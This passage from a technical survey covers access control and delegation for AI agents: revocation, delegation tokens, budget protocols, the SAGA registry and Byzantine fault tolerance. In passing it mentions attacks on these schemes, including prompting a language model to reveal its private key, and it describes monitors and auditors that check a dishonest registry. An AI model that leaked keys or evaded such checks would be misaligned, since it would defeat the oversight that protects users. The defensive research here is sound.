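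Jacob and Hartenstein show that event graphs like Matrix's have these properties no matter how many replicas are Byzantine, as long as the correct ones can eventually reach one another without depending on the dishonest ones. A typical consensus protocol needs at least 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f dishonest ones, so it would fail in a room where a third of the servers were dishonest.

A Byzantine replica can still withhold events from some replicas, flood others with useless events, or backdate its own. It can also equivocate by sending one event to East and a different one to West. Because the two events have different hashes, East and West treat them as separate concurrent updates, exchange them as usual, and can combine them with the merging rule. The Byzantine replica can't alter old events, forge another server's signature, or permanently prevent honest replicas from converging.

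The guarantee is only that honest replicas end up with the same permissions, which may not be the ones an honest administrator wanted. It also sets no deadline, so an event that was supposedly sent a month ago may still arrive and change the result. The Matrix Conference's *Practical Insights on Matrix from Decentralized Systems Theory* (2025) distinguishes a logbook, in which new entries can't invalidate old ones, from a chronicle, like the one Matrix keeps, in which they can.

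Jacob and Hartenstein also outline how permissions can fit into such a system, an approach they later called eventually consistent access control. In their model, each replica checks an event twice. When the event arrives, the replica checks it only against the event's own history and permanently rejects it if the sender lacked permission there. Every correct replica makes the same decision because that history is the same everywhere. Later, the replica orders all accepted events and skips those that a concurrent revocation has invalidated. It keeps the skipped events because another late arrival could change the order and make them valid again. If replicas discarded them on arrival, the result would depend on which event arrived first.

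The order resembles the one in Matrix. It puts revocations before other events, then sorts by the sender's level, highest first, and uses hashes to break the remaining ties. Participants at the same level cannot revoke each other's permissions.

These results concern a simplified model, and the proofs are sketches. Jacob and colleagues point out that Matrix itself still relies on an informal specification and on software that nobody has formally verified. They think formal methods could have caught early on the flaw that led to the 2025 repair. They have begun with a much simpler system for managing groups and have verified parts of it with automated proof tools.

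### Revocation in GUARDTs

*GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, November 2026) describes a design that adds permissions to shared documents and other structured data that people edit on their own devices. It settles conflicts between writes and revocations without ranking the senders. The name stands for Guarded Unforgeable Algebraic Replicated Data Types.

Suppose Alice keeps a shopping list in such a system. The first event in its graph gives her full control. She lets Planner read and edit the whole list, and Planner lets Buyer edit only the entry for a table. Each grant refers to the earlier grant that authorises it and can't give more access than that grant does. When Buyer edits the entry, every replica receives an event with a salted hash of the change, a code that reveals nothing about the contents. Only replicas whose owners may read the change receive the change itself, which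 they can check against the hash. Finder therefore couldn't read the list, but it would still learn who had given whom access to which entries.

Whoever issued a grant can revoke it, along with any grants that descend from it, so Alice can revoke Buyer's access even though Planner granted it. Suppose she revokes it after receiving Buyer's first edit but before receiving its second. Every replica keeps the first edit because it is a predecessor of the revocation, but drops the second when the revocation arrives because the two are concurrent. Replicas also drop any edit that Buyer makes later and backdates, since it looks concurrent too. This rule can discard edits made in good faith, but it means Buyer gains nothing by pretending not to have received the revocation.

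Reading follows a different rule. Buyer loses access only to changes whose authors knew of the revocation when they made them. Buyer may still read changes made concurrently with the revocation, because their authors may already have sent them and nobody can take them back.

Kuessner and colleagues prove three guarantees that hold even when some replicas are Byzantine. First, only authorised edits affect the document. Second, correct replicas send a change only to those allowed to read it. Third, every authorised edit eventually reaches every correct replica allowed to read it, unless a revocation cancels the edit. They also prove that colluding replicas can't gain more access than honest ones have given them. When no event is concurrent with a revocation, the system makes the same decisions as a central server would.

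Permission checks took little time in tests run on one desktop computer without network delays. Creating, sending and receiving an edit took about 114 microseconds in total, only about 4 microseconds (4%) more than in a similar system that signed events but had no permissions. Signatures took most of the time.

A revocation was much slower if it cancelled edits that a replica had already applied, because the replica had to rebuild the document without them. With 100,000 edits, this took 147 to 194 milliseconds. A saved copy from just before the revocation cut the time from 194 to 2 milliseconds when only the last edit had to be removed. When the revocation cancelled edits from the start of the history, the saved copy didn't help, and the extra bookkeeping raised the time from 147 to 236 milliseconds.

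In this system, a participant can revoke only grants that descend from its own, so Planner and Buyer can't each revoke the other's access. Nobody can revoke Alice's control, so her position is much like that of a Matrix room's creator. A dishonest grantor can also abuse the rule against concurrent edits. Planner could revoke Buyer's access and backdate the revocation to when it granted that access. All of Buyer's edits would then be concurrent with the revocation, and every replica would drop them, including those that Alice had read and approved of.

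If the Bank agent took its permissions from such a graph, it would have to handle payments differently from edits, because a late revocation can cancel an edit but can't recover money already paid. Dougal suggests that sensitive operations could wait until the arbiter has made them final, while others go ahead at once. The Bank agent could accept Buyer's request immediately but pay only after the request had entered a closed epoch with no revocation before it. Any revocation that arrived later would then count as coming after the request, even if its sender had backdated it.

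## Delegation tokens that agents carry and verifiers check

With delegation tokens, Buyer attaches proof of its permission to every request, so the Bank agent needs only Alice's public key in advance. Nobody has to share the permission graph, whereas a Matrix server needs a room's history to work out who may do what.

Most services instead keep an access list of what each user may do. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, explains why such lists make it hard to pass permissions on. Planner can't change the bank's list, so it has to ask Alice to add Buyer. If she doesn't answer, Planner may share its own password with Buyer, and then the bank can't tell the two apart or block only Buyer. If Alice does add Buyer, the list doesn't show that Planner asked her to.

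A chain of tokens does show this. Alice can hold Planner responsible for what Buyer does, and Planner can hold Buyer responsible, so Alice doesn't need to know who Buyer is. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) argues that tokens also scale better than lists when agents exist only briefly.

### From Alice to the Bank

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, specifies such a chain in detail. In Alice's case, three parties would each sign one item:

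| Item | Signed by | Made out to | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's token | Alice | Planner's public key | Pay up to $500 from Alice's account to shop A, B or C, until 18:00. Planner may pass this on once. |
| Planner's token | Planner | Buyer's public key | Pay up to $200 from Alice's account to shop A, until 15:00. Buyer may not pass this on. Hash of Alice's token. |
| Buyer's request | Buyer | the Bank agent | Pay shop A $150 under Planner's token. Time of signing and a random number. |

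The $500 and $200 are limits on a single payment, because a signed token can't keep count of what Buyer has already spent. When the three items arrive, the Bank agent checks the following:

1. Alice's signature on her token is valid.
2. The key that Alice's token names has signed Planner's token, and the hash in Planner's token matches Alice's token.
3. Planner's token is no broader than Alice's in any respect. Here $200 is less than $500, shop A is on Alice's list, 15:00 is before 18:00, and Planner has passed the permission on only once.
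4. The payment is within the limits of Planner's token, which hasn't expired.
5. The key that Planner's token names has signed the request within roughly the last 30 seconds, and the Bank agent hasn't seen its random number before.

The Bank agent can do all this without contacting Alice, Planner or a server. If East and West both accept requests, each request should name one of them. Otherwise Buyer could send the same request to both, and neither would have seen the random number before.

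Buyer has to sign each request because tokens pass through prompts, tool results and messages that other programs can read. Someone who copies Planner's token can't use it without Buyer's private key. Without the hash, Buyer could attach Planner's grant to another token that Alice gave Planner, such as one for her office budget, and charge the table to the office.

Tokens also help with the confused deputy problem. Buyer works for many customers. If the bank let it pay from any of their accounts on its own authority, a misleading message from one customer could get it to spend another's money. With tokens, Buyer has no such general authority and pays only under the token it received for the job.

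The parties that handle the chain can read it. For example, Buyer can see Alice's $500 limit in the token that Planner forwards. But Finder and the other agents never receive the chain, so it reveals much less than flooding Alice's permissions would.

### Authority along a path is an intersection

If each grant is a set of permitted actions, an agent at the end of a chain may take only the actions that are in every set:

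authority of the path = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

The intersection of spending limits is the smallest limit, and the intersection of shop lists is the set of shops on every list. *Vouchsafe* (2026) states the rule formally and notes that adding a link to a path can never expand the path's authority.

The same rule can include what each agent's operator allows it to do. In an example from Red Hat, Bob may read finance and administration documents, and his summarising agent may read finance and engineering documents. When Bob delegates to the agent, it can read only finance and public documents, which gives it two of the five documents in the demonstration, compared with Bob's three. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to obligations as well, so if Planner needs a person's approval for some action, Buyer does too.

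Designs differ on what to do when an agent tries to grant more than it has. If Planner wrote "up to $800 at shop A or D", a verifier that computed the intersection of that grant and Planner's own permissions would allow up to $500 at shop A. Niyikiza's rules instead reject the whole chain, and *AgentCap* (2026) treats a wider grant as malformed. Neither approach lets Planner exceed its permissions, but under the stricter rule its mistake would also block a legitimate payment of $150.

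Niyikiza also requires each request to rely on a single chain, which removes one source of disagreement between banks. Buyer therefore couldn't add a separate $50 grant from Alice to its $200 from Planner. Bucci and colleagues, however, list seven things that people can do offline and should be able to do online, and one of them is combining permissions from different sources in one request.

### Narrowing a token offline or at a server

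Planner can narrow its own token in some systems, while in others it has to ask a server for a narrower one.

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder add restrictions using keyed hashes, which are codes that only someone with the right key can compute. The bank uses a secret key to compute a code for Alice's token. To add a restriction, the holder hashes it with the current code as the key, then passes on the new code in place of the old one. Buyer can add restrictions to the token it receives, but it can't remove Planner's, because that would require the earlier code. The bank checks the token by repeating the calculation from its secret key.

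This is fast, but checking a macaroon requires the secret key, so any verifier can also forge one. Sharing that key is fine between two copies of the Bank agent but not among a thousand independent shops. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a shop can check a token without being able to create one. The holder writes restrictions in Datalog, a logic language, so the verifier needs a small logic engine to evaluate them. Niyikiza's format needs no such engine because it allows only a few kinds of restriction, such as ranges and lists, that a program can compare directly.

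*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a restriction works only if the verifier understands it. If Planner limits Buyer to "ergonomic chairs" and the bank's software ignores the unfamiliar rule, Buyer can buy anything. Niyikiza therefore requires verifiers to refuse a request if they don't recognise a restriction.

OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, issues tokens through a server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets an agent or service present its token to an authorisation server and receive a new one. In the standard's example, a website trades a user's token for one that works at a particular back-end service and lasts one minute.

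| | Macaroons | Biscuit | OAuth token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the token | the holder | the holder | the server |
| Contact with a server for each delegation | none | none | one round trip |
| What a verifier needs | the issuer's secret key | the issuer's public key | the server's public key or an answer from the server |

Every delegation goes through the server, so it can refuse one after Alice has withdrawn her permission. But Planner has to wait for the server each time and can't delegate while it is down.

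The new token can list the agents that handled the request earlier. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) overlooks this option when it says that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. But under the standard, the list is only informational, and services must not use earlier agents to decide on access. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that recording a chain doesn't narrow the permission, so the server has to reduce it at each step. Red Hat's demonstration uses the list format but departs from the standard by limiting access to the permissions that everyone on the list shares.

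### Current proposals for agents

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) adds delegation tokens to A2A and the Model Context Protocol. It uses Biscuit tokens for chains of delegation and a simpler signed token for a single step. In one example, a user's system lets a coordinating agent use search and email for 30 minutes with a $5 budget. The coordinator then gives a research agent access to search only, with a $1 budget. Each delegation must include a purpose, in this case a query about climate policy. When the research agent finishes, it can add a signed record of its result and costs.

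These chains are small and quick to check. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In a test with two calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP accounted for about 2.4 of the 2,749 milliseconds the test took. Prakash ran everything on one computer, so the figures don't include delays between companies.

AIP also blocked all 600 attacks in a security test that ran six kinds of attack 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four kinds. They missed delegations that exceeded the permitted number of steps and delegations with no stated purpose, but only because ordinary tokens have no rules about either. The test therefore shows that the software enforces AIP's rules, but it provides little evidence about attacks those rules don't cover. A research agent could still misuse a search it has permission to make, or sign a false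 record of its results.

Several similar proposals, including Niyikiza's, are Internet-Drafts. These working documents expire after at most six months, and their authors can change or abandon them at any time. Niyikiza's draft expires on 17 December 2026 unless he renews it. The IETF asks people to cite Internet-Drafts only as work in progress.

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) also lets holders narrow permissions and requires verifiers to check every link in the delegation chain. Another draft, the IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), adds similar rules to existing OAuth tokens. Other drafts still use an authorization server. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve the list of agents through repeated token exchanges, with different amounts of disclosure.

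Both AIP and Niyikiza's draft let the issuer cap the number of delegations. Bucci and colleagues think such caps backfire. If Buyer may not delegate to a helper program, it can still give the program its private key or forward the program's requests as its own, and then the record no longer shows who acted. Niyikiza partly agrees, warning that a cap set too low encourages agents to reuse broader tokens.

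All these designs also depend on an agent keeping its private key secret. Bucci and colleagues doubt that it can, since a clever prompt might get a language model to reveal the key. One remedy they discuss is to keep the key in a separate, ordinary program that signs requests for the agent and blocks dangerous ones.

### Revoking a token

None of the five checks on Buyer's request would reveal that Alice withdrew Planner's permission an hour ago. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of his draft and recommends short token lifetimes. He argues that a system can't both let verifiers work offline and revoke individual tokens. AIP likewise relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour.

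Other designs have the verifier look up each token's status. *AgentCap* rechecks every link for revocation each time. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes real-time revocation that also cancels everything further down the chain. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) would let verifiers cache the status for a few minutes, or up to an hour where the risk is low. If the status service is down, a verifier that guards something valuable should refuse requests.

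*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares a token to a cached copy of a permission. Processors cache data because fetching the original takes longer, but a cached copy becomes outdated when another processor changes the original. A token can also become outdated because it records a permission that existed when someone signed the token.

He simulated a single agent updating sales records to compare four ways of limiting the damage. The agent performed 100 operations per tick, an arbitrary unit of time, and had already lost its permission at tick 0. In the formulas, v is the number of operations per tick and d is the network delay.

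| Strategy | Most operations possible after revocation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice to everyone who holds the permission | v × d | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| Expiry after L ticks | v × L | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| Check on use, with a new check every c ticks | v × (d + c) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 |
| Allowance of n operations | n | 50 |

The result for check on use assumes a delay of 1 tick, while the result for immediate notice assumes 5. With a delay of 5 ticks, check on use would have allowed 2,800 operations. The name "check on use" is also misleading, because the simulated agent checked only every 23 ticks. Checking before every operation would remove the wait between checks and leave only the delay, but it would require contacting the status service each time. If several verifiers ran the checks, the theorem on deny lists implies that they would also have to agree with one another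 to keep a refusal in force.

Immediate notice works less well when a recipient is offline, which the formula doesn't account for. The authority must either wait for the recipient or leave the recipient's copy valid. In Alice's case, the notice should go to the Bank agent, because a dishonest Buyer could ignore it.

The last bound follows from how the allowance works. Suppose a token permits n operations and the agent has used k of them when Alice withdraws the permission. The agent can still perform the remaining n − k operations, but then it must ask the authority for a new token, and the authority refuses. The agent can therefore never perform more than n operations after the withdrawal, however fast it works.

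The large gap between 6,000 and 50 depends partly on the numbers Parakhin chose. At 100 operations per tick, a token that expired after half a tick would also have allowed only 50 operations. But an allowance sets the same limit at any speed. If the agent became ten times faster, the half-tick token would allow 500 operations and the allowance would still permit 50.

The bound applies to each token separately. If Planner delegates to four agents and each of the five holds an allowance of 50, together they can perform up to 250 operations after the withdrawal. Allowances of 10 would keep the total at 50, but each agent would then need a renewal every 10 operations instead of every 50. Parakhin assumes that a renewal takes one tick, while the simulated agent uses up 50 operations in half a tick. Unless it requested its next allowance early, it would spend two thirds of its time waiting.

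Someone other than the agent also has to count the operations, since a dishonest Buyer could ignore its own counter. If East and West counted separately, Buyer could use 50 operations at each. Making the token valid at only one of them prevents this.

Nothing in the main scenario was random, so all ten runs gave exactly the results that the formulas predict. This confirms that the program follows the formulas, but not that real systems would. The ranking changed in a banking scenario with a delegation chain of ten slower agents, where immediate notice let through about 15 operations on average, compared with 32 for allowances of 60. In a third scenario, an allowance did 184 times better than expiry, but the token could never expire because its lifetime was 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended after 300.

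The simulations had at most ten agents and assumed a central authority that always knew the current permissions. They also counted every operation equally, but an attacker could use the remaining operations for whatever does the most harm. With Planner's limit of $200 per payment, 50 payments could cost Alice $10,000 if the bank didn't also track her total spending. Revocation also can't erase information an agent has already read.

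### Budgets and lost replies

Planner could give ten agents a token for $200 each, and the Bank agent would find every chain valid, because issuing a narrower token doesn't reduce what Planner can still delegate. AIP has the same gap because its budgets are limits written into tokens, and its verifiers don't add up what agents spend.

The Bank agent's running total solves this for payments from Alice's account. But agents may also spend through several services, none of which has a record of the others' payments. Planner then has to divide its budget among its agents so that their shares never add up to more than the total. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that even a correctly divided budget can be overspent when a reply gets lost. It also cites an earlier catalogue of 63 budget overruns in production systems.

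Their main example works like this with Alice's agents. Planner has $400 and gives $200 each to Buyer and to another agent, Scout:

1. Scout spends its $200.
2. Buyer sends a payment of $200, but the confirmation gets lost.
3. Planner waits, concludes that Buyer has crashed, and takes back Buyer's $200.
4. Planner gives the $200 to Scout, which spends it.
5. Buyer's original payment goes through.

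The agents have now spent $600, although no share was too large when Planner assigned it. Waiting longer in step 3 doesn't solve the problem, because Planner still can't tell a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late.

Zhu and Wang propose dividing a budget into units that each have exactly one owner. Delegating moves units from one agent to another instead of copying a spending limit. Before an agent sends a payment, a trusted store that the agent can't edit reserves the maximum the payment could cost. The reservation records the payment, its recipient and a unique key, so the payment service can recognise a repeated request and won't pay twice.

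Once the request goes out, the money stays in quarantine until one of three things happens:

- The payment service signs a receipt. The store records the actual cost as spent and releases any remainder.
- The payment service signs a statement that it never accepted the payment and has blocked it from going through later. The store releases the full amount.
- Nobody can establish what happened, and the store writes the money off.

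At every moment, the following must hold:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = issued

After step 2 of the example, Scout's $200 counts as spent and Buyer's $200 is in quarantine, which accounts for the whole $400. Planner has nothing left to give Scout, so the third payment can't happen.

The protocol also covers agents that receive money from several others. If Buyer and Scout both pass their budgets to a third agent, that agent may add them up only if they consist of different units, so two references to the same $200 still count as $200.

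When a connection breaks, agents on each side can keep spending the units they already own. Zhu and Wang prove that unassigned money can't safely remain available to both sides, because neither can tell whether the other has spent it. Assigning the money in advance avoids this problem, but some of it may go unused, as with a split account.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with two programs that explored the possible sequences of events in small models. They also ran two processes with real databases and made them crash at chosen points. Spending stayed within the budget in every case they tried, including lost and repeated messages, broken connections and late payments. The tests also caught deliberately faulty versions of the protocol, including one that returned money after a timeout.

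The paper doesn't test the protocol with language models or in a working business. The guarantee also requires every payment to pass through a service that enforces the maximum charge and signs truthful receipts. If that service signs false receipts, or if Buyer has a credit card that bypasses it, Alice can still lose more than she allowed. If the assumptions hold, the protocol can't spend more than her limit, but it can lock up some of her money indefinitely.

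## The SAGA agent registry, replicated or audited

Delegation tokens let the Bank agent check Buyer's permission without asking anyone, but they don't help Planner find Buyer or give Buyer's owner a say in who may contact it. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central service, the Provider, that does both. The Provider registers users and agents and stores a contact policy for each agent. When the policy allows a contact, the Provider hands out a one-time key, which the two agents use to create an access token. After that, they communicate directly.

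The token only lets the agents start a conversation. If Planner then wants Buyer to spend Alice's money, Buyer still needs a chain of permissions that leads back to Alice.

### One contact request

Each user registers with the Provider once, after an outside identity service confirms that the user is a real person. The user can then register agents. For example, Buyer's owner signs Buyer's address and public keys and uploads them with a contact policy and the public halves of a batch of one-time keys. The Provider stores the public halves, while the private halves stay with Buyer.

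The contact policy also limits how many one-time keys another agent may get. Suppose Buyer's owner allows 15 keys for Alice's Planner and 25 for any agent from Alice's company. Planner matches both rules, so the Provider applies the more specific one and allows it 15. The limits apply to each agent separately, so a colleague of Alice's with four agents could get 100 keys in total.

A contact request from Planner to Buyer has eight steps:

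1. Planner opens an encrypted connection to the Provider and asks for Buyer.
2. The Provider checks Buyer's policy and the number of keys Planner has left. If both allow the contact, it sends Buyer's address, its certificates and the public half of one one-time key, and deducts that key from Planner's total.
3. Planner checks that Buyer's owner signed the address and the key.
4. Planner connects to Buyer, and each checks the other's certificate.
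5. Planner sends Buyer the one-time key, along with the Provider's signature on Planner's own registration.
6. Buyer checks both, and the two agents compute a shared secret.
7. Buyer creates a token that records its expiry time, the number of requests it allows and the agent it belongs to. Buyer encrypts the token with the shared secret and sends it to Planner.
8. Planner attaches the token to every request, and Buyer checks that it belongs to Planner, hasn't expired and has requests left.

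In step 6, the agents use Diffie-Hellman key exchange to compute the same secret without sending it. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Planner's private key is 6, so its public key is the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. Buyer's one-time private key is 15, so its one-time public key is the remainder when 5¹⁵ is divided by 23, which is 19. Planner divides 19⁶ by 23, Buyer divides 8¹⁵ by 23, and both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. Real keys use numbers so large that nobody can work back from a public key to the private one.

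If each token allows 10 requests, Planner's 15 keys cover 150 requests, and Planner has to return to the Provider only once every 10 requests. A larger allowance would save time, but it would also let anyone who took control of Planner make more requests. For agents in Asia and Europe with a Provider in the western United States, Syros and colleagues estimated that SAGA, at 10 requests per token, added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 and 365 seconds. The language models spent most of the task time generating text.

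Buyer's owner can block Planner at any time by changing the policy. The Provider then stops giving Planner keys, but a token that Planner already holds may still work until it expires or runs out of requests. This limit is the same kind as the allowances in Parakhin's simulations, and SAGA keeps it low by handing out only one key at a time.

### A dishonest Provider

Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the protocol, although it may try to learn who contacts whom. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, drop this assumption. They consider an intruder or insider who controls part of the Provider, and sort the possible misconduct into six kinds: keeping honest users out, admitting users without checking their identity, exposing private data, ignoring or altering an owner's instructions,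 allowing forbidden contacts, and blocking permitted ones. They carried out 16 attacks on a test version, covering all six kinds.

Signatures prevent some lies by the Provider, such as directing Planner to an impostor, because Buyer's owner signed Buyer's address and keys. This protection requires an independent certificate authority to vouch for the owner's key, but in Syros and colleagues' test version the authority was part of the Provider.

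No signature shows that the Provider applied the latest policy. Suppose Finder keeps sending Buyer useless offers, so Buyer's owner blocks Finder. A dishonest Provider could confirm the change and then keep giving keys to Finder. The owner would find out only when Finder made contact again.

The owner can undo some of this damage by moving to an honest Provider, but can't take back leaked data or whatever Finder learned from Buyer in the meantime.

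### Replicas that crash

A registry on a single machine also fails whenever that machine does. The usual remedy is to run several copies, called replicas, that keep the same numbered log of commands and carry them out in order. If the replicas start in the same state and every command always has the same effect, they stay in the same state. This requires consensus on which command each log entry holds. If entry 7 blocks Finder and entry 8 is Finder's request for a key, the request fails, but it succeeds if the two entries are swapped.

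*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, a widely used consensus protocol designed to be easy to learn. In Raft, a leader settles the order of commands. It gives each command the next number in its log and sends it to the other replicas. Once a majority of replicas, including the leader, has stored the command, the leader carries it out. If the other replicas stop receiving messages from the leader, each waits for a random time before standing for election, so two seldom stand at once. A candidate needs votes from a majority, and replicas vote only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as their own.

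Raft needs 2f + 1 replicas to survive f crashes, so it needs three to survive one. Suppose replicas A and B have stored the block on Finder, but C hasn't when A crashes. A new leader needs two votes, which must come from B and C. B won't vote for C because C's log lacks the block, so only B can win, and the block survives. With only two replicas, a majority would require both, so a single crash would stop the registry.

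Liskov (2010) gives the general argument in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. The group must be able to continue when f replicas don't answer. But those f may only be slow, and f of the replicas that did answer may crash afterwards. At least f + 1 replicas must therefore store each command, in addition to the f that might not answer.

### Replicas that lie

Raft assumes that replicas fail only by stopping, so it doesn't protect against a leader that sends conflicting messages to different replicas. Suppose there are three replicas, A, B and C, and C is the leader. C sends A a version of entry 7 that blocks Finder, sends B a version that contains Finder's request for a key, and then votes for both. If two votes are enough, A and B can each count their own vote plus C's, and the two honest replicas decide on different versions of entry 7.

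Requiring all three votes would prevent this, but then C could stop every decision by staying silent. A fourth replica solves both problems. Suppose A, B and D are honest, C is still the leader, and a decision needs three votes. If C tells A and B that entry 7 is the block and tells D that it is Finder's request, the block gets three votes (A, B and C) and the request gets two (C and D). If C stays silent, the other three can replace it and continue.

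A group large enough to make a decision is called a quorum. The four replicas succeed because any two of their quorums share at least two members, and only one of those can be a liar:

| Replicas | Votes needed | Smallest overlap between two quorums | What one liar can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | make honest replicas disagree |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | stop all decisions |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | neither |

*Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) states the two conditions in general form. Any two quorums must share an honest replica, and there must be a quorum without any liars. With n replicas and up to f liars, the second condition means that a quorum can have at most n − f members. Two quorums of that size share at least

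2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

members. To include an honest one, the overlap must have at least f + 1 members, so n − 2f ≥ f + 1, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1. For f = 1, that is four replicas.

The first practical protocol to reach this minimum on networks like the internet was PBFT, from Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. With four replicas, it would record the block on Finder as follows:

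1. Buyer's owner sends the signed command to the leader.
2. The leader gives it number 7 and sends it to the other three replicas.
3. Each of the three checks the command and makes sure it hasn't already accepted a different entry 7. It then tells all the others that it accepts this one.
4. Once a replica knows that three replicas, including the leader, support the same entry, it tells all the others so.
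5. Once a replica has three such messages, counting its own, it carries out the command and replies to Buyer's owner.
6. Buyer's owner accepts the result after two replicas give the same answer, because at least one of them must be honest.

Step 3 stops a dishonest leader from getting two versions of entry 7 accepted. Step 4 protects the entry if the leader is replaced. By the time any honest replica carries out the command, at least two honest replicas hold signed proof that entry 7 is the block. A new leader must collect reports from three of the four replicas, so at least one report comes from a replica that holds this proof. The new leader must rely on the proof rather than the majority. Liskov points out that after a dishonest leader sends different versions to different replicas, honest replicas that received the wrong one may agree with the dishonest ones.

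The extra steps take many more messages. In Raft with three replicas, the leader sends each command to two others and receives two answers, four messages in total. PBFT with four replicas needs 3 messages in step 2, 9 in step 3 and 12 in step 4, or 24 in total. In general, PBFT with n replicas needs 2n(n − 1) messages per command. To survive three faults, PBFT needs 10 replicas and 180 messages, while Raft needs 7 replicas and 12 messages.

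### Signatures and time limits

Signing messages doesn't remove the need for 3f + 1 replicas when messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive, as a post on the blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains. In the example with three replicas, signatures would let A and B compare what the leader had sent them and prove that it lied, but they might not be able to compare in time.

The argument compares three situations. In the first, B has crashed, and A and C propose the block for entry 7. They must eventually decide on the block without B. In the second, A has crashed, and B and C must eventually decide on Finder's request. In the third, A and B are both running, but the messages between them are delayed. C signs one version for A and another for B with its own key, so it doesn't need to forge signatures. A receives the same messages as in the first situation, so it decides on the block. B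 receives the same messages as in the second, so it decides on the request.

If every message between honest replicas is certain to arrive within, say, one second, A and B can wait that long and compare. Signatures then make a large difference:

| Longest message delay | Signatures | Participants needed for a single decision | Replicas needed for a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| known | no | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
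| known | yes | no minimum share of honest participants | 2f + 1 |
| unknown, or reliable only some of the time | yes or no | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* shows why three participants aren't enough without signatures, even when messages arrive on time. If C tells A to attack and B claims that C told it to retreat, A can't tell whether B or C is lying. With signed messages, B would have to produce a retreat order signed by C. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* works out the minimum number of participants for networks where the limit on message delays is unknown, or holds only after some unknown time. In those networks, signatures don't reduce the minimum.

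A replicated service needs more honest replicas than a single decision does, because its users must be able to tell which answers are right. Decentralized Thoughts (2021) calls this requirement provable agreement. If two replicas give Planner different answers about Buyer's policy, Planner can't tell which one is lying. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (Abraham, Devadas and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol for such services that needs only 2f + 1 replicas when message delays are limited.

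Castro and Liskov warn that relying on a time limit is risky because an attacker can slow down honest replicas until the others take them for faulty and exclude them. This is usually easier than breaking into them. Their protocol may stop producing decisions while messages are late, but it never produces conflicting ones. *Simple-IT* (2026), a protocol that uses no signatures, also requires that fewer than a third of the replicas be dishonest.

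### Agreement on a false entry

Consensus gives the replicas the same record, but that record may be false. Lamport and colleagues show this with a lying commander who sends three lieutenants three different orders. The lieutenants tell one another what they received, and each obeys the majority order, or retreats if there is none. They all do the same thing, although the commander never gave them all the same order. Castro and Liskov note that a dishonest user with permission to write to a file can fill it with garbage; every honest replica then stores that garbage.

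In SAGA, if the outside identity service confirms a false name, four honest replicas will all record it. If the registry also listed skills, the replicas could agree on exactly what Finder's owner had claimed, but not on whether Finder can compare prices.

Agreement is much more useful for permission statements such as the block on Finder, because the replicas only have to agree on when the block takes effect. Once the block is entry 7, every honest replica refuses Finder's requests from entry 8 onwards. East and West need this guarantee for Frey and colleagues' deny list.

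### Four ways to secure the Provider

Laws and colleagues divide the Provider into a controller, which handles requests and applies the policies, and a database. In their standard version, Raft replicates both parts, which protects against crashes but not against a part that sends false information. They then propose four designs that deal with this problem.

The first, SAGA-BFT, replaces Raft with Byzantine consensus in both the controller and the database. It prevents every kind of misconduct except the exposure of data, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas in each part are dishonest. Each replica still holds the data and can leak it, so adding replicas gives an intruder more places to steal it from. If one company runs four identical copies, a single flaw or insider could compromise them all, which would exceed the one-third limit. To reduce this risk, Castro and Liskov recommend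 giving each replica different software, a different administrator and a different password.

In SAGA-MON, the company that hosts the Provider runs a monitor that compares two records, one of the requests and answers exchanged with users and one of the changes in the database. Every successful request should match exactly one change, and every change should match a request. The monitor also keeps its own copy of the expected state to check whether each contact should have been allowed. It waits briefly for matching entries to arrive before raising an alarm. In the tests, a wait of 100 milliseconds was enough to avoid nearly all false alarms between the east and west coasts of the United States. The design can't detect leaks, and users have to trust the hosting company and its records. The monitor also can't tell whether the Provider checked a new user's identity unless those records include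 the Provider's exchanges with the identity service.

SAGA-AUD needs no special access, because ordinary users test the Provider with requests whose correct answers they know. In each round, an auditor makes four checks:

- It tries to register a user with invalid credentials, which the Provider should refuse.
- It registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it, which should fail.
- It registers two agents that may not contact each other and checks that the Provider keeps them apart.
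- It registers two agents that may contact each other and checks that the Provider connects them.

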